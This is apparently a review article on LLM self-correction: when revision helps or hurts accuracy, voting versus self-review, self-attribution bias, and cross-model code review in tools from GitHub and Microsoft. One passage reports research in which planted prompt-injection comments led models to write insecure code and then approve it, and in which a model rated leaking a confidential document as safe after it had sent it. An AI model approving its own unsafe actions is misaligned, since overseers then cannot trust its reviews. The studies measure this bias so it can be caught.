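To measure how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones, a team has to record whether each answer was right before and after revision, because overall accuracy isn't enough. For example, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revision. Reitich shows that the model could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers and still ended up with that score.

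Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, kept those records for 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer with no outside information and no separate evaluator. The share of right answers lost therefore corresponds to *fb*, and the share of wrong answers recovered to *cr*. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school maths) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal reasoning). The break-even column below comes from applying the formula to some of the published counts.

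| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Break-even | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |

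The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because nearly nine in ten of its initial answers were right, while the smaller model had few right answers to begin with.

The results are better in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), which includes newer models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaged over the models, revision improved accuracy on every benchmark. Models changed right answers to wrong ones at rates of up to 2.1% on SAT questions and up to 13.25% on two much harder benchmarks. There were exceptions to the improvement, such as in Codenames, a word-association game, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and played worse as a result.

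False alarms are a problem for current models too. *ExeCRE* (2026) counted how often code-correction methods using GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 criticised programs that were already correct. TextGrad and ConTested did so on many problems, and ConTested's accuracy stayed below its starting point throughout. The ExeCRE method, which discards any test that comes from a reference program with a reliability score below 0.95, raised far fewer false alarms, and its accuracy kept improving in later rounds.

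Measurements from one round can also predict what happens over several. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, modelled a process that runs for a fixed number of rounds and gives every answer, right or wrong, another chance to change. In the notation used here, accuracy after *t* rounds is

*L* − (1 − *fb* − *cr*)^*t* × (*L* − *p*), where *L* = *cr* / (*cr* + *fb*)

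The limit *L* equals the break-even accuracy for one revision. With the illustrative rates, a generator that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 72%, 80% and 84% over three rounds and approaches 92%, while one that starts at 95% falls toward 92%.

Yang and colleagues compared these predictions with five rounds of revision by eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on tasks such as maths, coding and general knowledge. The predicted and actual curves matched closely. In one test they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values between 0% and 100%, and its accuracy always ended at about the same level. Their prompt asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer, so a loop with a separate evaluator and a full history may behave differently.

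### Where the formulas go wrong

The formulas treat every task as equally hard. Llama-3-8B solves problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If it had that same chance on every problem, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Rejected drafts come disproportionately from problems like these, so a new attempt after a rejection has a lower chance of success than *p*.

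Revision has trouble with the same tasks that new drafts fail. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly tried to repair failing programs. A program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had already passed, so many of the repairs were on tasks where a new draft might also have worked. For 38% to 49% of the programs that never recovered, the models returned the same wrong program for ten attempts. Just over half of the total improvement came in the first round. Giving the models the full history of attempts didn't help, and it reduced recovery by 7.5 points on one set of harder problems.

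The repair rate may also fall as models improve, because the remaining errors are the difficult ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Three older models aren't much evidence for a general rule. But if the pattern holds, break-even falls as first-draft accuracy rises, and a loop that once helped could start doing harm without any change to the evaluator.

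The resampling formula also assumes that the evaluator makes its mistakes independently. Iyengar examined eight LLM judges on 100 solutions to each of 500 maths problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right solutions and 51% of the wrong ones, so its catch rate was 49% and its false alarm rate 7%. About 78% of the solutions were right, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 87%, but selection by these judges reached only about 81%. The averages don't show that some wrong solutions are much more convincing than others. A third of the wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

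When judges share a mistake, collecting more verdicts doesn't help. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of right solutions from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share of right answers barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts added as much as 4.8 points. Different generators also share weaknesses. The success rates of Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B on individual maths problems had a correlation of 0.80, so another model may fail on many of the same problems.

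The catch rate depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 models, HumanEval's original tests caught 98.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but only 69% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are subtler, though its accepted programs are still more often right because it writes so few wrong ones. For evaluator models that give a score instead of a verdict, adjusting the threshold for each generator removed the effect. A team that upgrades its generator therefore needs to measure the catch rate again, even if it keeps the same evaluator.

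Small changes to the input can shift the rates too. Reitich had a model revise 357 working programs, and it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model. In a separate test on 500 arithmetic problems, one model solved each problem again after seeing another's solution. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it saw Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it saw Llama's, so a team that swaps the roles of two models can't reuse its old measurements.

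### Checking and extra attempts at equal cost

A fair test compares the loop with independent attempts on the same budget. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on programming problems. Repairing failed programs wasn't always better than writing new ones, especially on small budgets. Repair worked better when the model started from several different first drafts.

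In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran a more careful version on maths problems with three small Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). He counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and compared the method's accuracy with that of majority voting using the same number of tokens. He made 36 comparisons, each on 150 questions. No method was reliably better than voting in any of them, and in ten the method was reliably worse.

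Self-Refine made seven calls per question, with three rounds of criticism and revision. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, it scored exactly the same as a single answer. With the largest model, it scored 88.7% on school maths and 66.7% on harder problems, while voting scored 92.3% and 73.0% with the same amount of compute. Reflexion never retried with the smallest model, because the model judged all its own answers correct. When Mirzaei forced Reflexion to retry, it did worse than voting in every setting.

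He also tested the evaluator separately from the revision. He had a model write eight solutions and choose the best, then compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight.

| Model size | School maths: model chooses | School maths: vote | Harder maths: model chooses | Harder maths: vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
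| 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The gap nearly closes at 7 billion parameters, where the difference could be chance, though Self-Refine and the forced version of Reflexion were still clearly behind at that size. Much larger models may well choose better than a vote. The comparison favours the methods with checks because it ignores input tokens. When Mirzaei included them, the smallest model's disadvantage on school maths from choosing its own answer grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points.

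*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that independent attempts beat successive refinements for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The paper considers three explanations: voting among the independent answers may provide the advantage, the growing context may hurt refinement, or the model may explore less once it has seen its earlier answers. If the last explanation is right, showing the generator all its old drafts could make it less likely to abandon a bad approach.

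Code is the main exception. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with new attempts for four models on HumanEval. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens and solved at least as many tasks for every model except the smallest, which has 8 billion parameters. A failed program often produces an error message, which probably explains much of the difference from the maths experiments, where the generator had only its own criticism. HumanEval is also an easy benchmark now, so most failures may be simple to fix. The paper suggests that weaker models should repair errors that have a clear diagnosis, but start again when a program runs and gives the wrong result.

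Whether an evaluator does better than more attempts can depend on how much computation is available. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with an evaluator that reasons through each solution, sometimes many times, and picks the one with the best average score. For the same number of solutions, the evaluator looked much better than voting. But once they counted the computation used for checking, the evaluator with Llama-3.1-8B needed eight times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, it needed four times as much to match voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

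Voting stops improving after a certain number of attempts, about 128 in the Llama experiment, because it can't pick out a right answer that is rare, as a good evaluator can. The evaluator's advantage was greatest on the hardest problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%. When a developer does use checks, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution. They estimate that a tenfold larger budget is best spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

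Every fixed rule in Iyengar's comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. A single verdict per solution was close to the best choice for the maths problems but lost 2.6 points on the science questions. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH in a simulation, mainly because small budgets didn't cover even one of its attempts. Planning from a small labelled trial, usually with 32 attempts per task, came within 0.8 points of the best choice. For a team that already has a test set, such a trial probably costs less than running the wrong design for a month.

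### The gap between generating and verifying

The usual argument for an evaluator is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. For example, checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. A model can check the answer to a factual question only if it already knows something about the subject or can look it up.

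*The Future of Facts* (2026) studied how this gap develops by controlling how much data about a fact a model received in training. With very little data, the model could neither state the fact nor recognise it. With more, it could recognise a correct statement but not produce one, and with enough it could do both. All the frontier models the paper tested showed the same pattern. A second call without a search tool is therefore most likely to help with facts that have moderate coverage in the training data. When a fact is obscure, the evaluator can't recognise the correct answer either, and when it is famous, the first answer is usually right.

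Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widened the gap, but the smaller models' verdicts were less useful. A wide gap may therefore reflect a weak generator rather than a good evaluator. Asking for more reasoning effort didn't close the gap.

The size of the gap also depends on how the program asks for and combines the judgments. In Iyengar's tests, Weaver, a system that merges the scores of many evaluators into one, chose the right maths solution 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On the science questions, Weaver scored about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge. Training can also help. Singhi and colleagues found that a small model trained to check maths solutions reached the same accuracy as the untrained version with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation.

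## Whether a model can judge its own work

The easiest evaluator to set up is the model that wrote the draft. Reports disagree on how well this works, partly because developers use "self-review" for several arrangements. The model can check its answer while writing it, or the program can prompt it for a review afterward, either in the same conversation or in a new one that contains only the draft and the criteria. Using a different model separates the review further from the writing.

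| Arrangement | What the reviewing model receives | What this step removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same call | Its own response so far | Nothing |
| Same conversation | The whole conversation, with the draft as its own earlier turn | The need to judge the answer while writing it |
| Fresh context | The draft and the criteria, as text from the user | The earlier conversation, and the draft's place in it as the model's own turn |
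| Different model | The same text as in a fresh context | The generator's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and with them some of its habits and gaps in knowledge |

Model calls are stateless, so moving a review into a fresh context only means copying less text into the call. But the shorter call may omit information the reviewer needs. If it contains only the support email, nothing tells the evaluator that the customer asked about a refund, so the developer has to include the customer's message too.

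Commercial products that use another company's model as the reviewer usually also run the review in a separate call with new instructions. If the results improve, any of these three changes could be responsible.

### Self-correction without outside information

The best-known negative result, from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), concerns reviews in the same conversation. The paper studied "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model revises its own answer without outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). GPT-4 answered 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 from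 HotpotQA, so a change of one percentage point in its accuracy is only one or two questions.

| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds | With the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
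| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The last column follows the method of earlier papers, including Reflexion, which had reported large gains by stopping revision as soon as an answer matched the answer key. The gains disappeared when Huang and colleagues removed the key. GPT-3.5 did worst on CommonSenseQA, perhaps because its wrong options often look relevant and a request to review the answer pushed the model towards one of them. Llama 2, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on school maths, while GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1.5 points.

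Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of the Self-Refine experiments, where the model had to write text using a given set of concepts. The feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With those prompts, seven calls raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers put the full instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. A team with a working loop can run the same test by moving the evaluator's criteria into the generator's prompt. For example, if the 150-word limit on the support email appears only in the evaluator's instructions, adding it to the first prompt might prevent some revisions.

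They also compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. With six responses, GPT-3.5 scored 83.2% on GSM8K using debate and 85.3% using a vote among independent responses. With nine responses, the scores were 83.0% and 88.2%. Debate scored higher than a single answer (76.7%), probably because it let the copies agree on an answer, which a vote does with less computation.

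The title's claim is no longer true in general. In the 2026 studies from the previous section, revision without outside information helped some open models and harmed others, and a group that included newer commercial models improved on average.

### Models that check themselves while thinking

Reasoning models often notice a mistake in their own chain of thought and go back to correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) investigated why other models rarely do this. The tests put the same mistake either in the user's message, which the model answered, or in the model's own response, which the model continued. A model that corrects the mistake only in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct it, so something else is preventing it from doing so in its own response.

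Tsui's "blind spot" measure is one minus the ratio of the two accuracies. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a mistake by the user and 20% of the time after the same mistake in its own response, its blind spot is 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%, even though some of the mistakes were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

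Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with their own mistakes than with the user's. When Qwen3-14B's response already contained a mistake, the model reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, with reasoning still off, raised the rate to 86.8%. Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical response in ordinary training conversations contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hmm", while the typical transcript from a reasoning model contains dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 such transcripts reduced its blind spot by 76%.

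Moving real drafts into a new call would probably bring a smaller gain, because Tsui planted the mistakes. Presenting the models' own mistakes as the user's text led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The models probably couldn't recognise many of the other mistakes, wherever they appeared.

If a reasoning model has already checked its answer, there may be few errors left for a separate review by the same model to find. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both set to high reasoning effort, on 116 recent programming problems. Each model reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft in a separate call, couldn't run the code, and had to return a final program.

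| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

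GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own work, and Claude gained nothing. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had done more of the checking the first time, since it averaged 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. Claude also left only ten failing programs to fix, and those were probably the hardest. The experiment doesn't include a second independent attempt by GPT-5.5 or a run at its higher effort setting, so the 12.9-point gain may come from more thinking in general. At least one of the fixes in the other pairings required no judgment, because the reviewer removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the answer, which a line of ordinary code could also have done.

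### How a draft's place in the conversation changes the verdict

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated code changes and computer actions on a scale of 0 to 10. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. In the other conditions, the model rated the action either in the same response that produced it or in reply to a follow-up question.

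In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software issues, and the projects' own tests determined which fixes worked. When the models rated the fixes in a fresh context, a randomly chosen working fix had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. That fell to 92% when the rating came in a follow-up turn and to 89% when it came in the same response. In those two settings, ratings rose more for failing fixes than for working ones, so the bias was largest on the fixes a reviewer should reject.

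Another test used prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads. The researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure changes, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure change when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated company's email system, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 after sending it. Shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

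Telling a model that it wrote the change had little effect by itself. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias also mostly disappeared in the coding tests when the earlier turn contained another model's code. It therefore seems to occur only when the text is in an earlier turn and the model really wrote it, though in some scenarios with phishing emails and fake warnings it also occurred with text the model hadn't written.

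The bias is easy to miss in testing because teams often try out a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. On such examples, the follow-up and same-response formats separated good code from bad as well as the fresh context did, at 99%. If a team chooses a threshold from that test, the reviewer could let through more of the agent's own bad code.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias, although Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models. The two experiments measure different behavior. Tsui tested whether a model recovers from a mistake partway through an answer, while Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates a finished action. Their tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in an agent's day-long run is unknown.

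### What a fresh session adds

Ratings show whether a reviewer is lenient, but a loop also needs the reviewer to find specific faults, and the evidence that a fresh context helps with this is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), planted five errors in each, and compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a new one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added reviewers from OpenAI and Google on the same 30 pieces. F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error.

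| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |
| Claude, fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Claude, fresh session with the draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, draft only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0 |
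| Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4, draft only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1 |

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* presented reviewing in a fresh session as clearly better than reviewing in the same session. It based this on the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2, but the other two runs scored 25.0 and 23.7. While rechecking the records, Song found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and excluded the run because the findings might not be real model output. The difference between one review in the same session and one in a fresh session would have been statistically significant with that run included, but without it the difference is 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

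The result that holds up is that a second review in the same session, with the first still visible, did clearly worse than a fresh review (p = 0.004). The second review found fewer planted errors than a single review and made more false complaints. A developer who wants a second review by the same model should therefore run it in a new session.

Two features of the design may hide a larger benefit from the fresh session. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the model reviewing its work in the original session hadn't made them there. Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly in models judging text they had just produced. Also, in the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, but the scoring program looked for keywords from a Korean answer key, so it may have missed correct findings.

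The fresh reviewer did worse with the original request than without it, which is harder to explain, since a reviewer that knows the requirements should be able to notice what is missing. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). For the other companies' models, leaving out the request changed F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, and Song didn't test those changes for significance. These results are weak grounds for hiding the requirements from an evaluator, especially since a draft can be free of errors and still fail to answer the question.

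### When a judge prefers its own style

A fresh context doesn't necessarily remove self-preference, a separate bias in which a model scores its own text above other text of the same quality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and linked this ability to self-preference. Khullar and colleagues describe two later findings. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, because models gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, which includes their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour text from related models.

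If familiarity is the cause, starting a new session won't help, because the draft will be just as predictable to the model. A different model from the same family might not help much either.

Researchers have since disputed how much of this preference is a mistake, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 using questions with verifiable answers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises their results as showing that most of the preference was legitimate, because models that write better answers also judge better. The preference did harm, according to the same summary, on questions the judge itself got wrong.

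A loop needs an evaluator for the questions its generator gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and always prefers its own answer to a worse model's. It would look like a good judge on most questions but would accept all of its own mistakes. Its agreement with human judges on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often it would catch errors in its own drafts. A team has to measure that rate on drafts the generator got wrong.

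### Why another model may make the same mistake

Using a different model to review the draft removes the familiarity, but that model may have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, according to Song, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models, which developers are also most likely to choose as evaluators.

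Open-ended reviews leave more room for models to differ, and in Song's data they differed somewhat. Two fresh reviews by Claude shared 52% of the planted errors that either of them found. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%, and a Claude review and a Gemini 2.5 Flash review shared 37%. Some of this difference may reflect how many errors each model finds. A Claude review from the original session and one from a fresh session shared 60%, so changing the session hardly changed which errors Claude found.

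These differences allowed a mixed pair to find more errors. In the first run, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. If the two models had missed errors independently, the mixed pair would have found about 96, so some errors were hard for both. On the 29 pieces for which every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%. That difference could be chance, and a team could get most of the gain by using GPT-5.4 twice.

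Reviewers can all make the same mistake when the material they review is misleading. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of agents that review code, includes a fault in Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers. Every model approved the faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated the intended behavior, and the models took this as evidence that the code worked. A fresh context wouldn't have helped, since the misleading text was in the material under review.

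In other cases, the material contains no sign of the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude found all five bugs of familiar kinds in code from its own model family, on every run and without a specification. But bugs that broke an unwritten convention could not be identified from the code alone, because the code was sound by any ordinary standard. A second model that reads the same code lacks the same information, which only a written specification or a person who knows the convention can supply.

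A different reviewer also makes its own mistakes. Song classified 187 of 1,995 false complaints by the OpenAI and Google models as caused by the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature in Claude's text didn't exist. The count is rough because Song used a keyword search to classify the complaints. This type of false alarm is a particular risk when the generator has more recent knowledge than the evaluator.

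### Reviews by a second model family

Developers already combine models in this way. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 code changes that AI agents had written and AI tools had reviewed. In 45,269 of them, the reviewer was a different product from the author. Other products reviewed almost all of Claude Code's changes in this set, while GitHub's Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own. Copilot can run models from several companies, so even when it reviewed its own changes, the author and reviewer may have been different models.

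In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a reviewing agent in Copilot's command-line tool that uses a model from a different family than the main agent's. The main agent can pass it a plan, a design, code or tests, and it returns a short list of concerns. GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks from real projects. The pair closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the larger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that involve three or more files and would normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. In one example, the reviewer flagged a proposed scheduler that would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

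GitHub attributes the benefit to using a reviewer from a second model family, arguing that a model reviewing its own work has "the same blind spots". The announcement has no comparison that could confirm this. Sonnet might have gained as much from a review by Opus or a fresh copy of itself, and GPT-5.4 alone might have scored higher than Sonnet. Since May 2026, the tool has also offered a Claude reviewer for sessions running on GPT models.

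Microsoft made a similar change to Researcher, an agent that writes long reports from web and company sources. In the new arrangement, called Critique, GPT writes the report and Claude checks that its sources are reliable, that it is complete and that each claim is supported. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), a Microsoft blog post, gauravanand compares Critique with the single-model version on 100 research tasks. Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. With five runs per task, these differences are very unlikely to be chance.

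But Critique also produces an improved report after reviewing the draft, so the comparison is between one pass of writing and two, and some of the gain in presentation may come from the extra pass. The reviewer also works from a rubric, and the post doesn't report a test in which GPT applied the same rubric to its own draft. Microsoft's more prominent figure is a 13.88% advantage over a competing research product from Perplexity, which doesn't measure how much the reviewer contributes.

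*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), an older academic experiment, compares feedback from the same model with feedback from another. Mistral-7B revised answers that might contain social stereotypes or toxic language. On all 12 tasks, it did better with feedback from a DeepSeek model than with a plain instruction to self-correct. But when Mistral first wrote out its own reasoning about the question, it did about as well as with DeepSeek's feedback on eight of the 11 kinds of stereotype. On questions about age, for instance, it scored 87.0% with the plain instruction, 98.8% with DeepSeek's feedback and 99.3% with its own reasoning.

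### Separating context, role and model

Of the three changes, a fresh context has the clearest benefit for judging risk and correctness, because Khullar and colleagues held both the model and the action constant. It is also cheap, though a follow-up question in the same conversation can cost less because the provider can reuse its processing of the earlier text. With a follow-up question, however, the reviewer is more lenient towards the agent's worst actions.

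The reviewer's instructions and any special training affect the result even when the model and the conversation stay the same. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts that asked Llama 2 to check its answers to school maths problems. After one round, its score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for any serious problems, and to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. Training can help more than wording. In the writing experiment by Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, an evaluator trained for its generator beat a much larger untrained one.

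The role may also partly explain why GPT-5.5 broke some of Claude's programs. Xiang and colleagues' prompt required the reviewer to return a complete program every time and didn't ask it to decide separately whether to change anything. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for tracking the median with one that failed. Asking for a verdict first, and for a revision only if the reviewer rejects the program, might have prevented some of the 13 losses, but nobody has tested this on the same problems.

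A reviewer from a different model family is often also more capable, and swapping the writer and reviewer roles can help separate the two effects. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude was the better reviewer for both its own programs and GPT-5.5's. That fits ability much better than difference, because if difference were the main benefit, each model should gain more from the other's review than from its own. Claude was also the better programmer. Writing the programs alone, it reached 91.4% at $0.23 per problem, compared with 89.7% at $0.44 when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts.

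The best evidence that using a different model as the reviewer matters comes from Song's ten tutorials. Setups with another company's model had F1 scores between 30.1 and 42.1, while Claude's ranged from 17.4 to 24.5. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer in the study, scored higher than Claude did in any setup. On code, however, Claude's fresh review scored 40.7, higher than GPT-5.4's best score of 37.2. Ten tutorials from one generator aren't enough to establish a rule, and Song didn't test these differences for significance, but the reviewer's ability alone can't easily explain why the ranking depends on the type of work.

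A team that wants to know which change is helping can run the comparisons that GitHub and Microsoft left out. It needs a few hundred of the generator's drafts, reliably labeled as good or bad. The generator reviews them first in the original conversation, then in a fresh context with the same instructions, and then in a fresh context with the full reviewer's prompt. The other model reviews the same drafts with the full reviewer's prompt and also attempts the original tasks alone. If the other model gets the best results on the tasks by working alone, it should probably be the generator.

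## What the evaluator can see

An evaluator can find only the errors that show up in the material it receives. Suppose a support email quotes a price and tells the customer that her refund is on its way. If the evaluator receives only the generator's summary ("I answered both questions and confirmed the refund"), it can judge little more than whether the summary sounds complete. If it receives the email and the price list, it can notice a wrong pricing tier. It needs access to the payment system to check whether anyone has issued the refund.

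The evidence behind a verdict is its grounding. The table lists three kinds, starting with the weakest.

| Grounding | What goes in | Errors that become visible | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The generator's own account | A summary or transcript of the work | Contradictions, and steps the generator admits to skipping | Anything the account leaves out or gets wrong |
| The finished artifact | The email, code or report, usually with the requirements | Missing parts, faulty reasoning, conflicts with supplied references | Whether the code runs, or whether an action took effect |
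| The state of the world | Test results, live pages, database records, usage figures | Failures that appear when someone uses the result | Whatever the test or measurement doesn't cover |

These kinds overlap in practice. A transcript may contain the raw output of a test, which is evidence about the world as long as the program copied it there and the model didn't retype it. But the evaluator sees only the tests the generator selected. Stronger grounding also isn't always worth adding, since no database can help an evaluator judge whether an email is polite.

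### The same agent under three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent, its tools and its task the same and changed only the evaluator. The agent edited a small web app, including its landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text, to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle it proposed a change, which the evaluator accepted or rejected. After a rejection, the program restored the last accepted version. Each of the three evaluators had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

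A simulator determined whether a change had worked. It measured four properties of the app (a clear call to action, page size, number of steps and length of text) and converted them into sign-ups from a fixed group of simulated visitors. The agent had no network route to the simulator. Before every run, the researchers confirmed this by having the agent try to fetch a secret string from the simulator's server and checking that it failed.

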